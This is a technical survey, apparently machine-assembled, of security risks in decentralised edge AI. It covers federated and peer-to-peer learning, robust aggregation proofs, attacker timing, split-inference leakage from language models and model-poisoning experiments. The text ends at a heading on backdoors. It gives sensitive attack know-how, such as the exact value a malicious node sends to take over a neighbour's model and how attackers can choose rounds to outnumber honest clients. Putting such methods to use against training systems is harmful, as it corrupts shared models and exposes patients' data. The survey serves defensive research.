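# Security risks of decentralised edge AI: synchronisation attacks, membership inference and API-based attacks

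## How edge AI is spread over many nodes, and who can attack it

Edge AI is AI that runs on or near the device that collects the data, such as a phone, a medical scanner, a factory controller or a car. A machine-learning model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Inference applies the trained model to new inputs. A central AI service does both in a data centre. Decentralised edge AI moves one or both onto many separate machines, called nodes, which may belong to different owners. The nodes exchange models, model updates or intermediate results over a network.

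Three classes of attack on such systems target the exchanges between nodes, the privacy of the people whose data trained the model, and the interfaces through which nodes accept requests. The severity of each depends on how the system divides the work and on the attacker's position inside or outside it.

### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose ten hospitals want a model that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. The simplest option is to buy one from a vendor, which trains the model in a data centre and copies it to a computer beside each hospital's scanner. New X-rays can then stay in the building, and the model does not change until the vendor ships a new version. Edge models are usually trained centrally and then deployed like this, according to guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security that took effect in July 2026. The Centre also notes that devices which process data locally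 often still rely on the cloud for model updates, coordination, monitoring data or fallback. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of edge AI security, describes an intermediate approach in which a node trains the central model a little further on its own private data.

Federated learning lets the hospitals train a model together without pooling their images. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google with phones in mind. A server sends the current model to the hospitals, each hospital trains it for a while on its own X-rays and returns the result, and the server averages what comes back. One such cycle is a round. If hospital k has nₖ images out of n in all, and returns the model wₖ, the new shared model is

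w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 images, and local training has moved one model parameter to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The server weights each value by the hospital's share of the images, so the largest hospital has the most influence. The result is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44, and every hospital starts the next round from that value. Since the server never sees the images, it has to rely on the image count each hospital reports.

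A federation of phones is far larger than one of hospitals, and each member takes part less often. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, put a typical federation of organisations at 2 to 100 members, each of which may join every round. For phones, they describe a population of a million to ten billion devices, from which the server picks 50 to 5,000 for each of 500 to 10,000 rounds, so a given phone will probably take part only once. A dishonest hospital can therefore watch the shared model change from round to round, but an attacker using phones would need to control many of them to do the same.

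Decentralised learning does away with the server. Each hospital exchanges models with a few others, its neighbours, and the graph of who exchanges with whom is the topology. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analysed the version that later security work has taken as representative. Each hospital trains on its own images, sends its model to its neighbours, and averages what it receives with its own. Hospital i's next model is

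xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t) − γ · gᵢ(t)

Here gᵢ(t) is the gradient, the direction in which the error on hospital i's own images grows fastest, and γ is the size of the step taken in the opposite direction. Wᵢⱼ is the weight that hospital i gives to hospital j's model, and is zero if the two are not linked. The weights for each hospital add up to one, and they are symmetric, so j influences i as much as i influences j. The formula averages the old models and adds the local step, but Lian and colleagues note that a node can also train first and average afterwards. In a ring of ten hospitals with equal weights, if one hospital's parameter is 0.2 after training and its neighbours' are 0.4 and 0.5, averaging moves it to about 0.37.

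During training, there are ten separate models instead of one shared model. They gradually converge, but more slowly between nodes that are further apart. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a chain of five users. Each user in the middle averages three models and the user at the end averages two, so an update from the far end arrives at 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/54, of its original strength. A node's neighbours therefore affect its model far more than more distant nodes do.

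Researchers long treated decentralised learning as a compromise for networks in which the nodes cannot all reach a central server, and some used it to keep data private. Lian and colleagues argued that it could also be faster, because a server has to exchange data with all n nodes, while a node in a ring does so with only two. On slow networks, they measured training up to ten times faster than with a central server. Its supporters also say that it protects privacy better than federated learning does, but Pasquini and colleagues reject this claim. Avent and colleagues point out that even without a server, somebody still has to choose the model and the algorithm and find out what went wrong when training fails.

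Split inference divides a single model between machines, and normally involves no training. Suppose a doctor at one of the hospitals wants to ask a large language model about a patient, but the model is too big for the ward's computer. In the protocol that Fan and Wang (2026) set out in *What Does the Server See?*, the ward's computer runs the first few layers and sends the resulting numbers, called intermediate activations, to a server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns the answer. It never receives the question as text, but Fan and Wang show that it can often rebuild the text from the activations. One company need not run all the remaining layers. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes frameworks that spread the layers over consumer machines, whose owners choose whether to host the client that sends the question,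 some of the later layers, or both.

### Rounds, late nodes and clocks

Nodes that train together need a rule for when to combine their work. In synchronous training, they wait for each other. McMahan and colleagues assumed synchronous rounds, as did Lian and colleagues, whose nodes usually follow a common clock and exchange models only when all of them have reached the same barrier.

A synchronous round can go only as fast as its slowest phone. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, describe a common remedy in which the server invites about 30 per cent more phones than it needs and keeps the fastest replies. This wastes the work of the slow phones and biases the model towards the owners of fast ones. It also lets an attacker who can slow a phone down keep its data out of the model. Slowness alone is poor evidence of an attack,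 because Avent and colleagues expect 5 per cent or more of the phones in any round to drop out for ordinary reasons such as a low battery.

Asynchronous training lets each node report when it is ready, so a node may compute its update from an outdated version of the model. *Optimization Trade-offs in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2026) measures this staleness as the number of changes the server makes to the model between giving a node its task and applying the node's result. If the server applies one other hospital's result while hospital A is still training, A's result has a staleness of 1. Many schemes give stale updates less weight. FedAsync, which *FedPSA* (2026) places among the earliest of these schemes, sets the weight by the gap between the node's version of the model and the current one. Mathematical guarantees for asynchronous training usually assume that staleness is bounded.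 According to *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, asynchronous training keeps the convergence rate and accuracy of synchronous training as long as staleness stays within a bound, though delays can still slow it in practice. An attacker who controls the delays may be able to push staleness past that bound.

Asynchrony also weakens secure aggregation, a cryptographic privacy defence that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. If the server changes the model after every arrival, it has to see each update individually. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the server collect a small batch of updates, ten in most of their tests, before it changes the model. This makes secure aggregation possible again and also lowers the maximum staleness, because the server changes the model less often.

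Some designs rely on real clocks. *SyncFed* (2025) timestamps updates using the Network Time Protocol, the internet's usual method of setting clocks, and notes that uneven network delays and drifting clocks can put updates in the wrong order. A system that only numbers its rounds is much less vulnerable to a false clock, because it depends on the order of model versions rather than the time.

### Where an attacker can stand

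NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a presentation of that taxonomy, Vassilev lists four capabilities: control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code, and the ability to send queries. An ordinary customer of a central service can only send queries. A hospital in a federation supplies part of the training set, influences the model's parameters, and can query its own copy without limit. Wingarz and colleagues note that at the edge, the user of a model may also train it and own the hardware, so the roles of user, provider and operator overlap.

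| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | Nearest equivalent on a central service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | Timing and volume of traffic; contents if encryption is missing | Delay or loss of messages; their contents if authentication is missing | Someone watching customers' traffic, with no view of training |
| Participant in federated learning | The shared model in each round it joins | Its own data and its own update | A contributor of training data, who does not see the unfinished model |
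| Neighbour in decentralised learning | The individual model of each adjacent node, every round | The model it sends, and so its neighbours' next models | No ordinary user; an insider comes closest |
| Server | Individual updates, unless secure aggregation hides them; activations in split inference | The shared model, the choice of participants, the answers | The operator, who also holds the raw data |
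| Owner or thief of a device | The model stored on it, its local data, the messages it receives | The software, model and inputs on that device | An intruder in the data centre |
| Remote caller of the interface | Answers to its own requests | The requests it sends; more if the software has flaws | A customer, with much the same powers |

An outsider can learn something about the model being trained even when the updates are encrypted. A 5G network encrypts the updates that phones send, but the base station broadcasts its schedule unencrypted, including which device is due to send or receive data and how much. Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026), in *FLINT*, picked up these schedules by radio on a testbed where three devices were training models. A synchronous round produces a recognisable pattern, with a burst of data as the shared model arrives, near silence while the device trains, and another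 burst as the update goes back. Each parameter takes about four bytes, so the size of the burst gives a rough idea of the model's size, and the length of the silence gives a rough idea of how much computation it needs. From these patterns, their classifier distinguished three families of neural network with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would mean no errors. This reveals the model's design but nothing about any patient, although it could help an attacker choose the next step. An outsider could not record these patterns from training inside one data centre, because it sends nothing over the public airwaves.

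An outsider can also interfere. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes a "middleman" who replaces or alters messages between the server and clients. Encryption with authentication lets the server and clients detect these changes, but the middleman can still hold messages back.

Participants have more access than outsiders because they are part of the system. Avent and colleagues distinguish honest-but-curious participants, which follow the protocol but study whatever they receive, from malicious ones, which also tamper with training. The same distinction applies to servers. A malicious hospital, for example, can send the server any numbers in place of an honest update. Researchers call a node that may send anything, through malice or fault, a Byzantine node. Robust aggregation rules limit how far a minority of such nodes can shift the average.

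A hospital in a federation receives only the average of all the hospitals' models, whereas a hospital in a ring receives the next hospital's own model, unmixed, every round. Each neighbour therefore sees part of what the server would see in a federation. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that this makes an ordinary user in decentralised learning as powerful as the server in federated learning.

Federated learning protects data from the server better than a central service does. The operator of a central service that trains on hospital data holds the X-rays, while a federated server holds model updates. Avent and colleagues note that these updates can contain no more information about a user than the raw data does, and usually contain much less. They add that plain federated learning carries no formal guarantee of privacy, and a malicious server can tamper with the model it sends out to learn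 more. In split inference over consumer machines, strangers can take the server's position. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) assumes an attacker who volunteers to host a block of layers and then receives the intermediate data of other people's queries.

The owner of a device has the clearest advantage over any customer of a central service. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) ranks access to an edge device in five levels: using its normal interface, timing its responses, measuring its power draw or radio emissions from close by, probing the wiring on its circuit board, and opening the chip, which takes a specialised laboratory. With complete access, an attacker can take the model away and try attacks on it in private. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, notes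 in the *Full AI Model Access* entry of its public catalogue of attack techniques that such offline work is hard to detect. Since the vendor has put the same model in all ten hospitals, an attack that exploits a weakness found on one stolen machine will probably work on the other nine.

A remote caller, who sends inputs and reads outputs as on any central service, gains less from the move to the edge. A central provider can log and limit all requests in one place, but oversight can be weaker at the edge. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, list reduced central logging among the effects of unstable network links, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that offline operation can delay both patches and oversight. However, Isakov and colleagues expect attacks that spy through a shared processor's memory cache to succeed less often at the edge, because an edge device typically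 serves one user and a cloud machine serves many.

One party can hold several of these positions at once. A hospital in a ring is a participant, a neighbour and the owner of a device, and the operator of a curious server can enrol a few clients of its own.

### The three classes of attack

"Synchronisation attack" has no settled meaning. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other computer-controlled machinery, uses "timing and synchronization attacks" for the manipulation of clocks, delays and message order, with false GPS or network time as the main examples. In machine learning, synchronising can also mean bringing the nodes' models into line with each other. An attacker can disrupt that even with messages that arrive on time, which most researchers would call poisoning. A definition for decentralised edge AI has to cover both uses, so a synchronisation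 attack here is an attack on when nodes exchange models or data, on the clocks they rely on, or on the shared model state they are meant to reach. Results for one of these targets are weak evidence about the others. For instance, a rule that filters out corrupted models may not help a node whose honest update arrives too late. The eavesdropping in *FLINT* falls outside the definition because it reads the timing of a round without disturbing it.

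Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to behave slightly differently on examples they have trained on than on new ones. If the ten hospitals had trained their model only on X-rays of patients with tuberculosis, proof that a person's X-ray was in the training set would reveal that person's diagnosis. The attacker may test the finished model or the updates and intermediate models that pass between nodes, which a central service keeps internal.

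An API-based attack goes through the application programming interface, the channel by which other programs or devices send requests to a model or its server. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* describes how attackers can use this access to, among other things, learn what kind of model is running, prepare deceptive inputs and feed them to the system. Isakov and colleagues also count a device's sensors as part of the interface, so their definition includes attacks that play a sound to a voice assistant. Requests can also exploit ordinary flaws in the software around the model, such as a server that doesn't require a password.

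The classes overlap because synchronisation attacks are defined by their target, membership inference by its goal and API-based attacks by their route. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* lists membership inference as something an attacker can do through the interface, so a study of membership inference through an API belongs to both classes.

The risks depend on how the system is built. A hospital that runs a vendor's finished model takes no part in training rounds, so attackers have no training updates to delay or average to corrupt. They can still target the copy of the model on its premises, the interface to that copy, the clocks the hospital's equipment depends on and the channel that delivers the vendor's updates. Attacks on exchanges during training require federated or decentralised learning, which the Canadian guidance does not describe as the usual way to build edge AI.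 In split inference, the activations sent can reveal a doctor's current query, even if no hospital's data was used to train the model.

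## What robustness proofs guarantee when nodes are missing or late

A server that simply averages updates has no protection against even one dishonest participant. Suppose five hospitals each return a value for one model parameter, and the four honest ones send 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.375. If the fifth sends 10, the average rises to 2.3, and a larger number would raise it further. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a calculation that a dishonest participant can't shift as easily. Researchers have proved that several of these rules keep the result close to what the honest nodes would have produced alone, as long as malicious nodes send a small enough share of the updates the server combines. That share can change every round as phones run out of battery and hospitals lose their connections.

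### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, which is 0.4 here. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, whose mean is 0.43.

Krum selects one whole update. Given n updates, of which f may be malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest others and chooses the update with the lowest total. In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each update is scored on its distances to the two nearest others. Krum chooses the hospital update of 0.3, which scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The updates of 0.2 and 0.4 each score 0.05, the update of 0.6 scores 0.13, and the attacker's update scores about 180.

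If the hospital that sent 0.6 joins the attacker and also sends 10, the median is still 0.4, but a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end keeps one of the 10s and rises to 3.57. Krum, configured for two attackers (f = 2), compares each update with only one other (5 − 2 − 2 = 1). The attackers' updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero and Krum selects 10. For this reason, Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 participants, as Maric and Abbas (2026) note in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*. With seven participants, Krum would compare each attacker's update with three others, only one of which could come from the other attacker.

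Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, use a common definition of what a robust rule promises. Let δ be the malicious share of the updates, which must be below one half, and let ρ² bound the average squared distance between honest updates. The expected squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is then at most

c · δ · ρ²

where c is a constant that depends on the rule. The error can therefore grow with the number of attackers and also with honest disagreement. Hospitals with very different patients send very different updates, which gives an attacker more room. The median and Krum meet this definition only after an extra step called bucketing, which averages the updates in small groups first.

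A rule that meets the definition in every round can still fail over many rounds, because an attacker can send errors that are small enough to pass for the normal noise of honest training but add up over time. The usual defence is to have each client send its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, which is less noisy than a single gradient. If the clients' data differ, some error remains however long training lasts.

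### How a safe population produces an unsafe round

A small group drawn from a mostly honest population can have a malicious majority. Maric and Abbas call a round with few participants a thin round and derive how often such rounds break a rule's assumptions.

Suppose that f of N clients are malicious and k clients take part. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, k) possible groups, and C(f, i) · C(N − f, k − i) of them contain exactly i malicious clients. If every group is equally likely,

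P(i malicious | k active) = C(f, i) · C(N − f, k − i) / C(N, k)

If the rule fails once the malicious share reaches a threshold τ, the chance of an exposed round is the sum of this expression over every i from τk upwards. Attendance also varies. If each client joins independently with the same probability, the overall exposure is an average over all values of k from 1 to N, weighted by how often each occurs:

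P(exposed) = Σₖ P(k active | k ≥ 1) · Σ_{i ≥ τk} P(i malicious | k active)

Over W independent rounds, the chance of at least one exposed round is 1 − (1 − P)^W. The table applies these formulas to 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, with a threshold of one half.

| Active clients | Malicious clients needed | Chance per round | Chance of at least one in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.6% | over 99.9% |
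| 4 | 2 | 4.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.66% | 96% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.067% | 29% |
| 20 | 10 | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 190,000 |

Four clients are worse than three because two attackers are enough in either case, and a fourth client is one more chance to draw an attacker. Maric and Abbas prove more generally that lower attendance makes the malicious share more variable, but that not every drop in attendance raises the risk.

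A server can use the same reasoning to choose how many clients to invite. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) proved a formula for a sufficient number of clients per round. If 10 per cent of clients are malicious, 26 per round give a 99 per cent chance that attackers never exceed the number the rule can tolerate in any of 500 rounds. If 20 per cent are malicious, the formula gives 57. The phone federations in the previous section pick at least 50 devices per round, so they are fairly safe from selecting too many attackers by chance if around a tenth of devices are malicious. Rounds with too few clients are a bigger problem for small federations and for nodes with patchy connections, such as the satellites and aircraft that Maric and Abbas consider.

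### Attackers that choose when to take part

The calculation so far assumes that malicious and honest clients turn up equally often. If malicious clients join with probability p_B and honest ones with probability p_H, the malicious share of a typical round is roughly

f · p_B / (f · p_B + (N − f) · p_H)

If the 90 honest clients each join 5 per cent of rounds and the 10 malicious ones join every round, an average round has 4.5 honest participants and 10 malicious ones, so 69 per cent of participants are malicious. If the honest clients joined half the rounds, that share would be 18 per cent.

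An attacker can also skip busy rounds and wait for rounds with few participants or, with satellites, for a predictable gap in coverage. Inviting clients at random removes some of this choice. However, if the server invites more phones than it needs and keeps the fastest replies, attackers regain some control, because malicious phones can skip the training and reply immediately. In the formula, jamming honest nodes lowers p_H and leaves the attackers' attendance unchanged. A company that trains on its own machines in a data centre does not have this problem, because outsiders do not decide which machines take part.

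### Training without complete rounds

In asynchronous training the server applies each update as it arrives, so it never has a full set to take a median from. Honest updates are also harder to recognise, because a hospital that started from a model ten versions old may send an update that points away from current updates, much as an attacker's would. Nodes that report more often also have more influence, so an attacker can gain influence by sending many updates while honest hospitals are still computing.

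Some proofs assume that flooding does not happen. In *Weight for Robustness* (2025), Dahan and Levy use a weighted robust rule and prove that it reaches the best possible rate of convergence when the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is convex. A convex loss has, roughly, a single valley, which is not true of the loss of a neural network. In *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026), Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues object that existing proofs assume a limit on either the delays of most clients or the share of updates that come from malicious clients, and that a flood can break both limits.

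Their own method, Throttle, gives less weight to repeated updates from the same client. A client's first update in a round has weight 1/n, and later ones have weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, where n is the number of clients and q is a number above 1. However many updates a client sends, its total weight stays below 1/n + 1/(q − 1). With 25 clients and q = 11, that limit is 0.14. The proof puts no limit on the share of malicious updates, but it assumes that all clients draw on the same data, which ten hospitals would not. In tests with 5 malicious clients out of 25, Throttle kept a high accuracy under floods of updates that badly damaged several other methods. Against an attack called Empire, its accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, while an older method with a buffer reached 96 per cent.

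Throttle is also vulnerable to clients that never report. A round ends, and the weights reset, only when every client has reported, so one such client keeps the round open and the honest clients' updates shrink towards zero.

*SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the missing updates. When an update arrives, the server first checks whether it differs too sharply from the client's last one. It divides the change in the client's update by the change in the model on which the client computed it, and rejects the update if this ratio is above the 80th percentile of past ratios. Next, the server estimates what every other client would have sent, using that client's last update and how its past updates changed with the model. It then takes the coordinate-wise median of these estimates, together with the new update if that passed the check.

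The proof assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that delays and estimation errors stay within fixed limits. In tests on clothing images with 20 per cent of clients malicious, SecureAFL misclassified 18 per cent of test images under an attack designed to evade it, and 12 per cent without an attack. Unprotected asynchronous training misclassified 90 per cent under the same attack, no better than guessing among ten classes. On a harder image set, SecureAFL's error under this attack was 35 per cent, slightly higher than Zeno++'s 32 per cent, but Zeno++ needs a trusted dataset on the server.

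The simulation behind these results picked clients uniformly at random, so malicious clients never reported more often than honest ones, and the tests provide little evidence about flooding. Late in training, the estimated updates still differed from the true updates by 59 per cent of the true updates' size. Gao and colleagues take this as support for their assumption because the error stays bounded, but the bound on the final model's error includes the estimation error and does not shrink with more training. A cut-off at the 80th percentile will also tend to reject about a fifth of updates when nobody is attacking.

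All of this work relies on a trusted server. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) replaces the server with several aggregators. Fewer than a third of them may be malicious or stop working, and messages can take any amount of time but must arrive eventually. In each round a public formula shuffles the clients into clusters, one per aggregator, so a malicious aggregator cannot shut out the same client every time. Each client hides its update behind a random mask and splits the mask into shares for all the aggregators. The aggregators add up the shares and remove only the combined mask, so none of them sees any individual client's update. To stop fast clients from dominating, each aggregator includes the clients it has included least often. In the paper's experiments, all but the slowest clients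 were represented almost equally.

With four aggregators, the protocol can tolerate one that is malicious, whereas customers of a central service have to trust its only operator. But the protocol does not protect against poisoned updates, because it assumes that clients may crash but never send false updates. It allows just under a quarter of clients to crash, and its problem definition assumes that leaving out any group twice that size would not change the best model. With 100 hospitals, 24 could crash, and any 52 would have to lead to the same model as all 100. That is unlikely if the hospitals that drop out have unusual patients.

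### When each node hears only its neighbours

Without a server, a node's safety depends on who its neighbours are. In a ring of ten hospitals with one attacker, only a tenth of the nodes are malicious. But the two hospitals next to the attacker each hear from one honest neighbour and one malicious one, so neither has an honest majority among its neighbours.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, turned this into a condition on two numbers. The first, b, is the largest total weight that malicious neighbours have around any honest node. The second, μ₂, is the algebraic connectivity of the graph left after deleting the malicious nodes. It is zero if that graph is already disconnected, and it grows as the graph becomes harder to cut in two. They proved that if 2b is at least μ₂, no algorithm can guarantee from these numbers alone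 that exchanging models brings the honest nodes closer to their true average. Their own rule, which shrinks the largest differences between a node's model and its neighbours' models, has a guarantee when 4b is less than μ₂.

If every node is connected to every other with weight 1, μ₂ equals the number of honest nodes and b equals the number of malicious ones. The general limit is then just under a third of nodes being malicious, and the limit for their rule is just under a fifth. In the ring, deleting the attacker leaves a chain of nine hospitals with μ₂ of about 0.12, while b is 1, so one attacker puts the ring far outside the guarantee.

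Having more honest neighbours does not necessarily help. Suppose two regional groups of hospitals are each densely connected internally but have few links between them. Attackers linked to both can keep the two groups' models apart by sending a different model to each, even though every hospital has plenty of honest neighbours. The attackers' position therefore matters a great deal, but *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) found that research on these attacks typically treats it as a secondary detail. An experiment that places attackers at random may underestimate the harm from an attacker who chooses which hospital to break into.

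Changing each node's neighbours every round makes a fixed position in the network less valuable to an attacker. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), each node pulls models from a few random peers, so an attacker cannot push its model to everyone. The drawback is that each node receives only a few models per round, and most of them may be malicious. With 10 attackers among 100 nodes and 5 pulls each, an honest node draws a malicious majority about 0.7 per cent of the time. Across the 90 honest nodes, this happens to at least one in about 46 per cent of rounds.

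### From a broken assumption to a damaged model

The proof no longer applies in an exposed round, but Maric and Abbas note that the model may survive one. They simulated 200 clients, of which 15 per cent were malicious and reversed the direction of their updates. With 30 per cent of clients active, the median brought the error below 0.001. With 3 per cent active, about a fifth of rounds crossed the threshold and the error stayed near 0.01. Training got worse but did not collapse, probably in part because they set the threshold at a malicious share of 0.33, so some exposed rounds still had an honest majority. The simulation was also simple, tracking the distance to a known answer without training a real neural network.

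*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) warns that when methods designed for every node taking part are run while only some do, a single round with a malicious majority can destroy the whole training. Otsuka and colleagues' delayed-momentum experiments are consistent with this. Two standard methods fitted with robust rules collapsed in the first pass through the data when only a tenth of clients took part.

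The conditions in a proof can also be stricter than necessary. When Allouah and colleagues trained on handwriting from 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, learning failed with fewer than 30 clients per round, about half the 57 that their formula requires. Similarly, the result on graphs rules out only a general guarantee based on b and μ₂. It does not prove that every ring with one attacker fails, and a finer analysis might find a guarantee for a particular graph.

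### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to skip any round with too few participants. Maric and Abbas tried a minimum of eight in their simulation with 3 per cent attendance. The error then fell smoothly, but an average round had only six participants, so the server discarded roughly three rounds in four and needed almost 300 to get near its final accuracy. Holding updates until eight had accumulated recovered most of the lost speed but mixed in older updates.

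A minimum of eight is also too small for a strong guarantee. By their own formula, a round of exactly eight has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the 0.33 threshold and a 2 per cent chance of being at least half malicious. The formula of Allouah and colleagues would give a minimum of 37, which means collecting updates for about six rounds before each change to the model. No minimum size helps much if the attackers take part in every round and the honest nodes rarely do.

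Maric and Abbas also propose trimming more values in rounds with few participants, though they did not simulate this. In a round of five hospitals, a trimmed mean that has to withstand two attackers drops the two highest and two lowest values for each parameter and keeps one. Even if all five hospitals are honest, it discards four of their values. The hospital with unusual patients is the most likely to have its values dropped, and Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out outliers can discard minority perspectives.

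Another untested proposal is to record attendance and limit the weight of clients that join much more or less often than expected. This could penalise a hospital for having a good connection. It does not work for phones that take part only once, and attackers can evade it by joining at a normal rate but all choosing the same rounds. If ten attackers each join 5 per cent of rounds, like everyone else, but always together, they will outnumber the honest clients in most of the rounds they join.

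Other methods limit the damage a malicious majority can do instead of preventing one. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) limits how far the gradient estimate can change from one step to the next, which bounds the harm even if every participant in a round is malicious. However, Allouah and colleagues point out that the proof relies on occasional rounds in which all clients take part.

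In the delayed-momentum method of Otsuka and colleagues, the server keeps the last momentum it received from each client and uses a scaled-down version whenever that client is absent. The robust aggregation rule is therefore always applied to the whole population, where attackers are a minority. In tests with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious and a tenth of clients active, the method was the most accurate in most settings, though it did poorly with some aggregation rules. With the constant Otsuka and colleagues use as an illustration, however, the proof allows at most about 0.2 per cent of clients to be malicious when a tenth of clients are active, which means none in a group of 25. The server also has to store each client's momentum separately, so ordinary secure aggregation cannot be used to hide individual updates from it.

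## Experiments on corrupting the models that nodes exchange

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a well-connected attacker in decentralised learning can replace an honest neighbour's model with one of its own choosing in a single round, rather than only shift an average. Later experiments test less obvious attacks, such as reducing the influence of honest nodes or planting hidden behaviour. Since 2025, several have targeted language models trained on machines whose owners do not trust one another.

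### Taking control of a neighbour's model

Suppose a hospital averages its own model with those of three neighbours, one of which is malicious. For one parameter, the hospital's own value is 2 and its honest neighbours send 1 and 3. The attacker wants the hospital to end up at 10. Four models go into the average, so they must add up to 40. The honest three supply 6, so the attacker sends 34. If m models go into the average and the attacker's target is T, it sends

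m · T − (sum of the other m − 1 models)

The attacker repeats this for every parameter, which replaces the whole model. To do the sum, the attacker needs to see every model that goes into the hospital's average, so it needs links to the hospital and all the hospital's other neighbours. This is a real obstacle in a large, sparse network with fixed links, but many decentralised systems let nodes choose their neighbours, so an attacker can add the links it lacks. It can also take over several hospitals in the same round by sending each a different model.

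The order of sending matters because the attacker has to know the other values before it chooses its own. A system can force all nodes to send at once, so the attacker has only last round's models to work from. If these were 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, the attacker would send 33.7 and the hospital would end up at 9.925. The error is small, and it shrinks later in training as the models change less between rounds. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on a victim that averaged its own model with those of one honest neighbour and the attacker. Using last round's models, the attacker controlled at least 98.7 per cent of the victim's model, and close to 100 per cent by the end of training.

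Clipping and the median both prevent such exact control. With clipping, a node limits how far any model it receives may lie from its own. If the hospital sets that limit at 1, the attacker's 34 counts as 3 and the average is 2.25. The median of the four values is 2.5, and nothing the attacker sends can move it outside the range from 1.5 to 2.5. With either method, the attacker can still shift the result slightly in the same direction every round. Clipping also distorts honest models when hospitals differ, because an honest value of 6 would count as 3 too.

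Pasquini and colleagues argue that robust rules hinder the takeover but do not fully prevent it. However, they did not test a median, and they tested clipping only on a different attack, which sends a victim's own model back to it. Clipping made that attack's privacy leak worse because it gives a node's own data more weight. The takeover requires only the sum of the other nodes' models, and in a fully connected network, secure aggregation reveals the previous round's sum to every node. Pasquini and colleagues still count secure aggregation as a defence because it hides individual models.

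A dishonest hospital in a federation could make a similar calculation from the last shared model if the server used a plain average. However, it would change the model for every hospital and could not target a particular one. A malicious federated server doesn't need this calculation because it can send each hospital any model. Many nodes in a densely linked decentralised network have that power, whereas only the server has it in a federation.

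### Drowning out honest nodes

*User Isolation Poisoning on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose models look ordinary. The attacker collects its neighbours' models, uses a neural network to learn how they relate to one another, and generates a model that raises the honest nodes' error while staying within the limits of two common checks, one that compares the directions of two models and one that measures the distance between them. The attacker knows the thresholds for both checks. The attack is meant to make the honest nodes' contributions count for less and less over many rounds, without cutting anyone's connection.

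The simulation had 40 honest nodes and 5 or 10 malicious ones, arranged in a ring or a grid. The nodes trained a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier than a neural network, for 50 rounds. On small colour photographs, the average training loss rose from 3 to 5 with five attackers and to 13 with ten. With ten attackers, accuracy on handwritten digits was 21.3 per cent lower in the ring than in the grid, where each node receives models from more neighbours. Attackers in a ring also separate the honest nodes into groups whose models can reach each other only through an attacker. A central server avoids this problem because all 40 honest nodes send their models directly to it.

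Li and colleagues summarise the damage as a 49.5 per cent drop in accuracy, but in their results that figure is the difference in accuracy between their attack and an older one on photographs of house numbers, not the loss compared with a network without attackers. In a larger simulation, with 100 honest nodes and 20 malicious ones in a ring, the difference from the same older attack was 17.9 per cent.

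The evidence on defences is limited. In a ring of five honest and five malicious nodes, the malicious models were closer to the honest ones than the models produced by two older attacks were. Li and colleagues do not report how many attackers a working filter would catch or how much accuracy honest nodes would lose by filtering. They exclude the median because they think it requires a server that sees every update. But a node can take the median of what its neighbours send, and other researchers have tested this against a different kind of attack.

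### Backdoors that spread between neighbours

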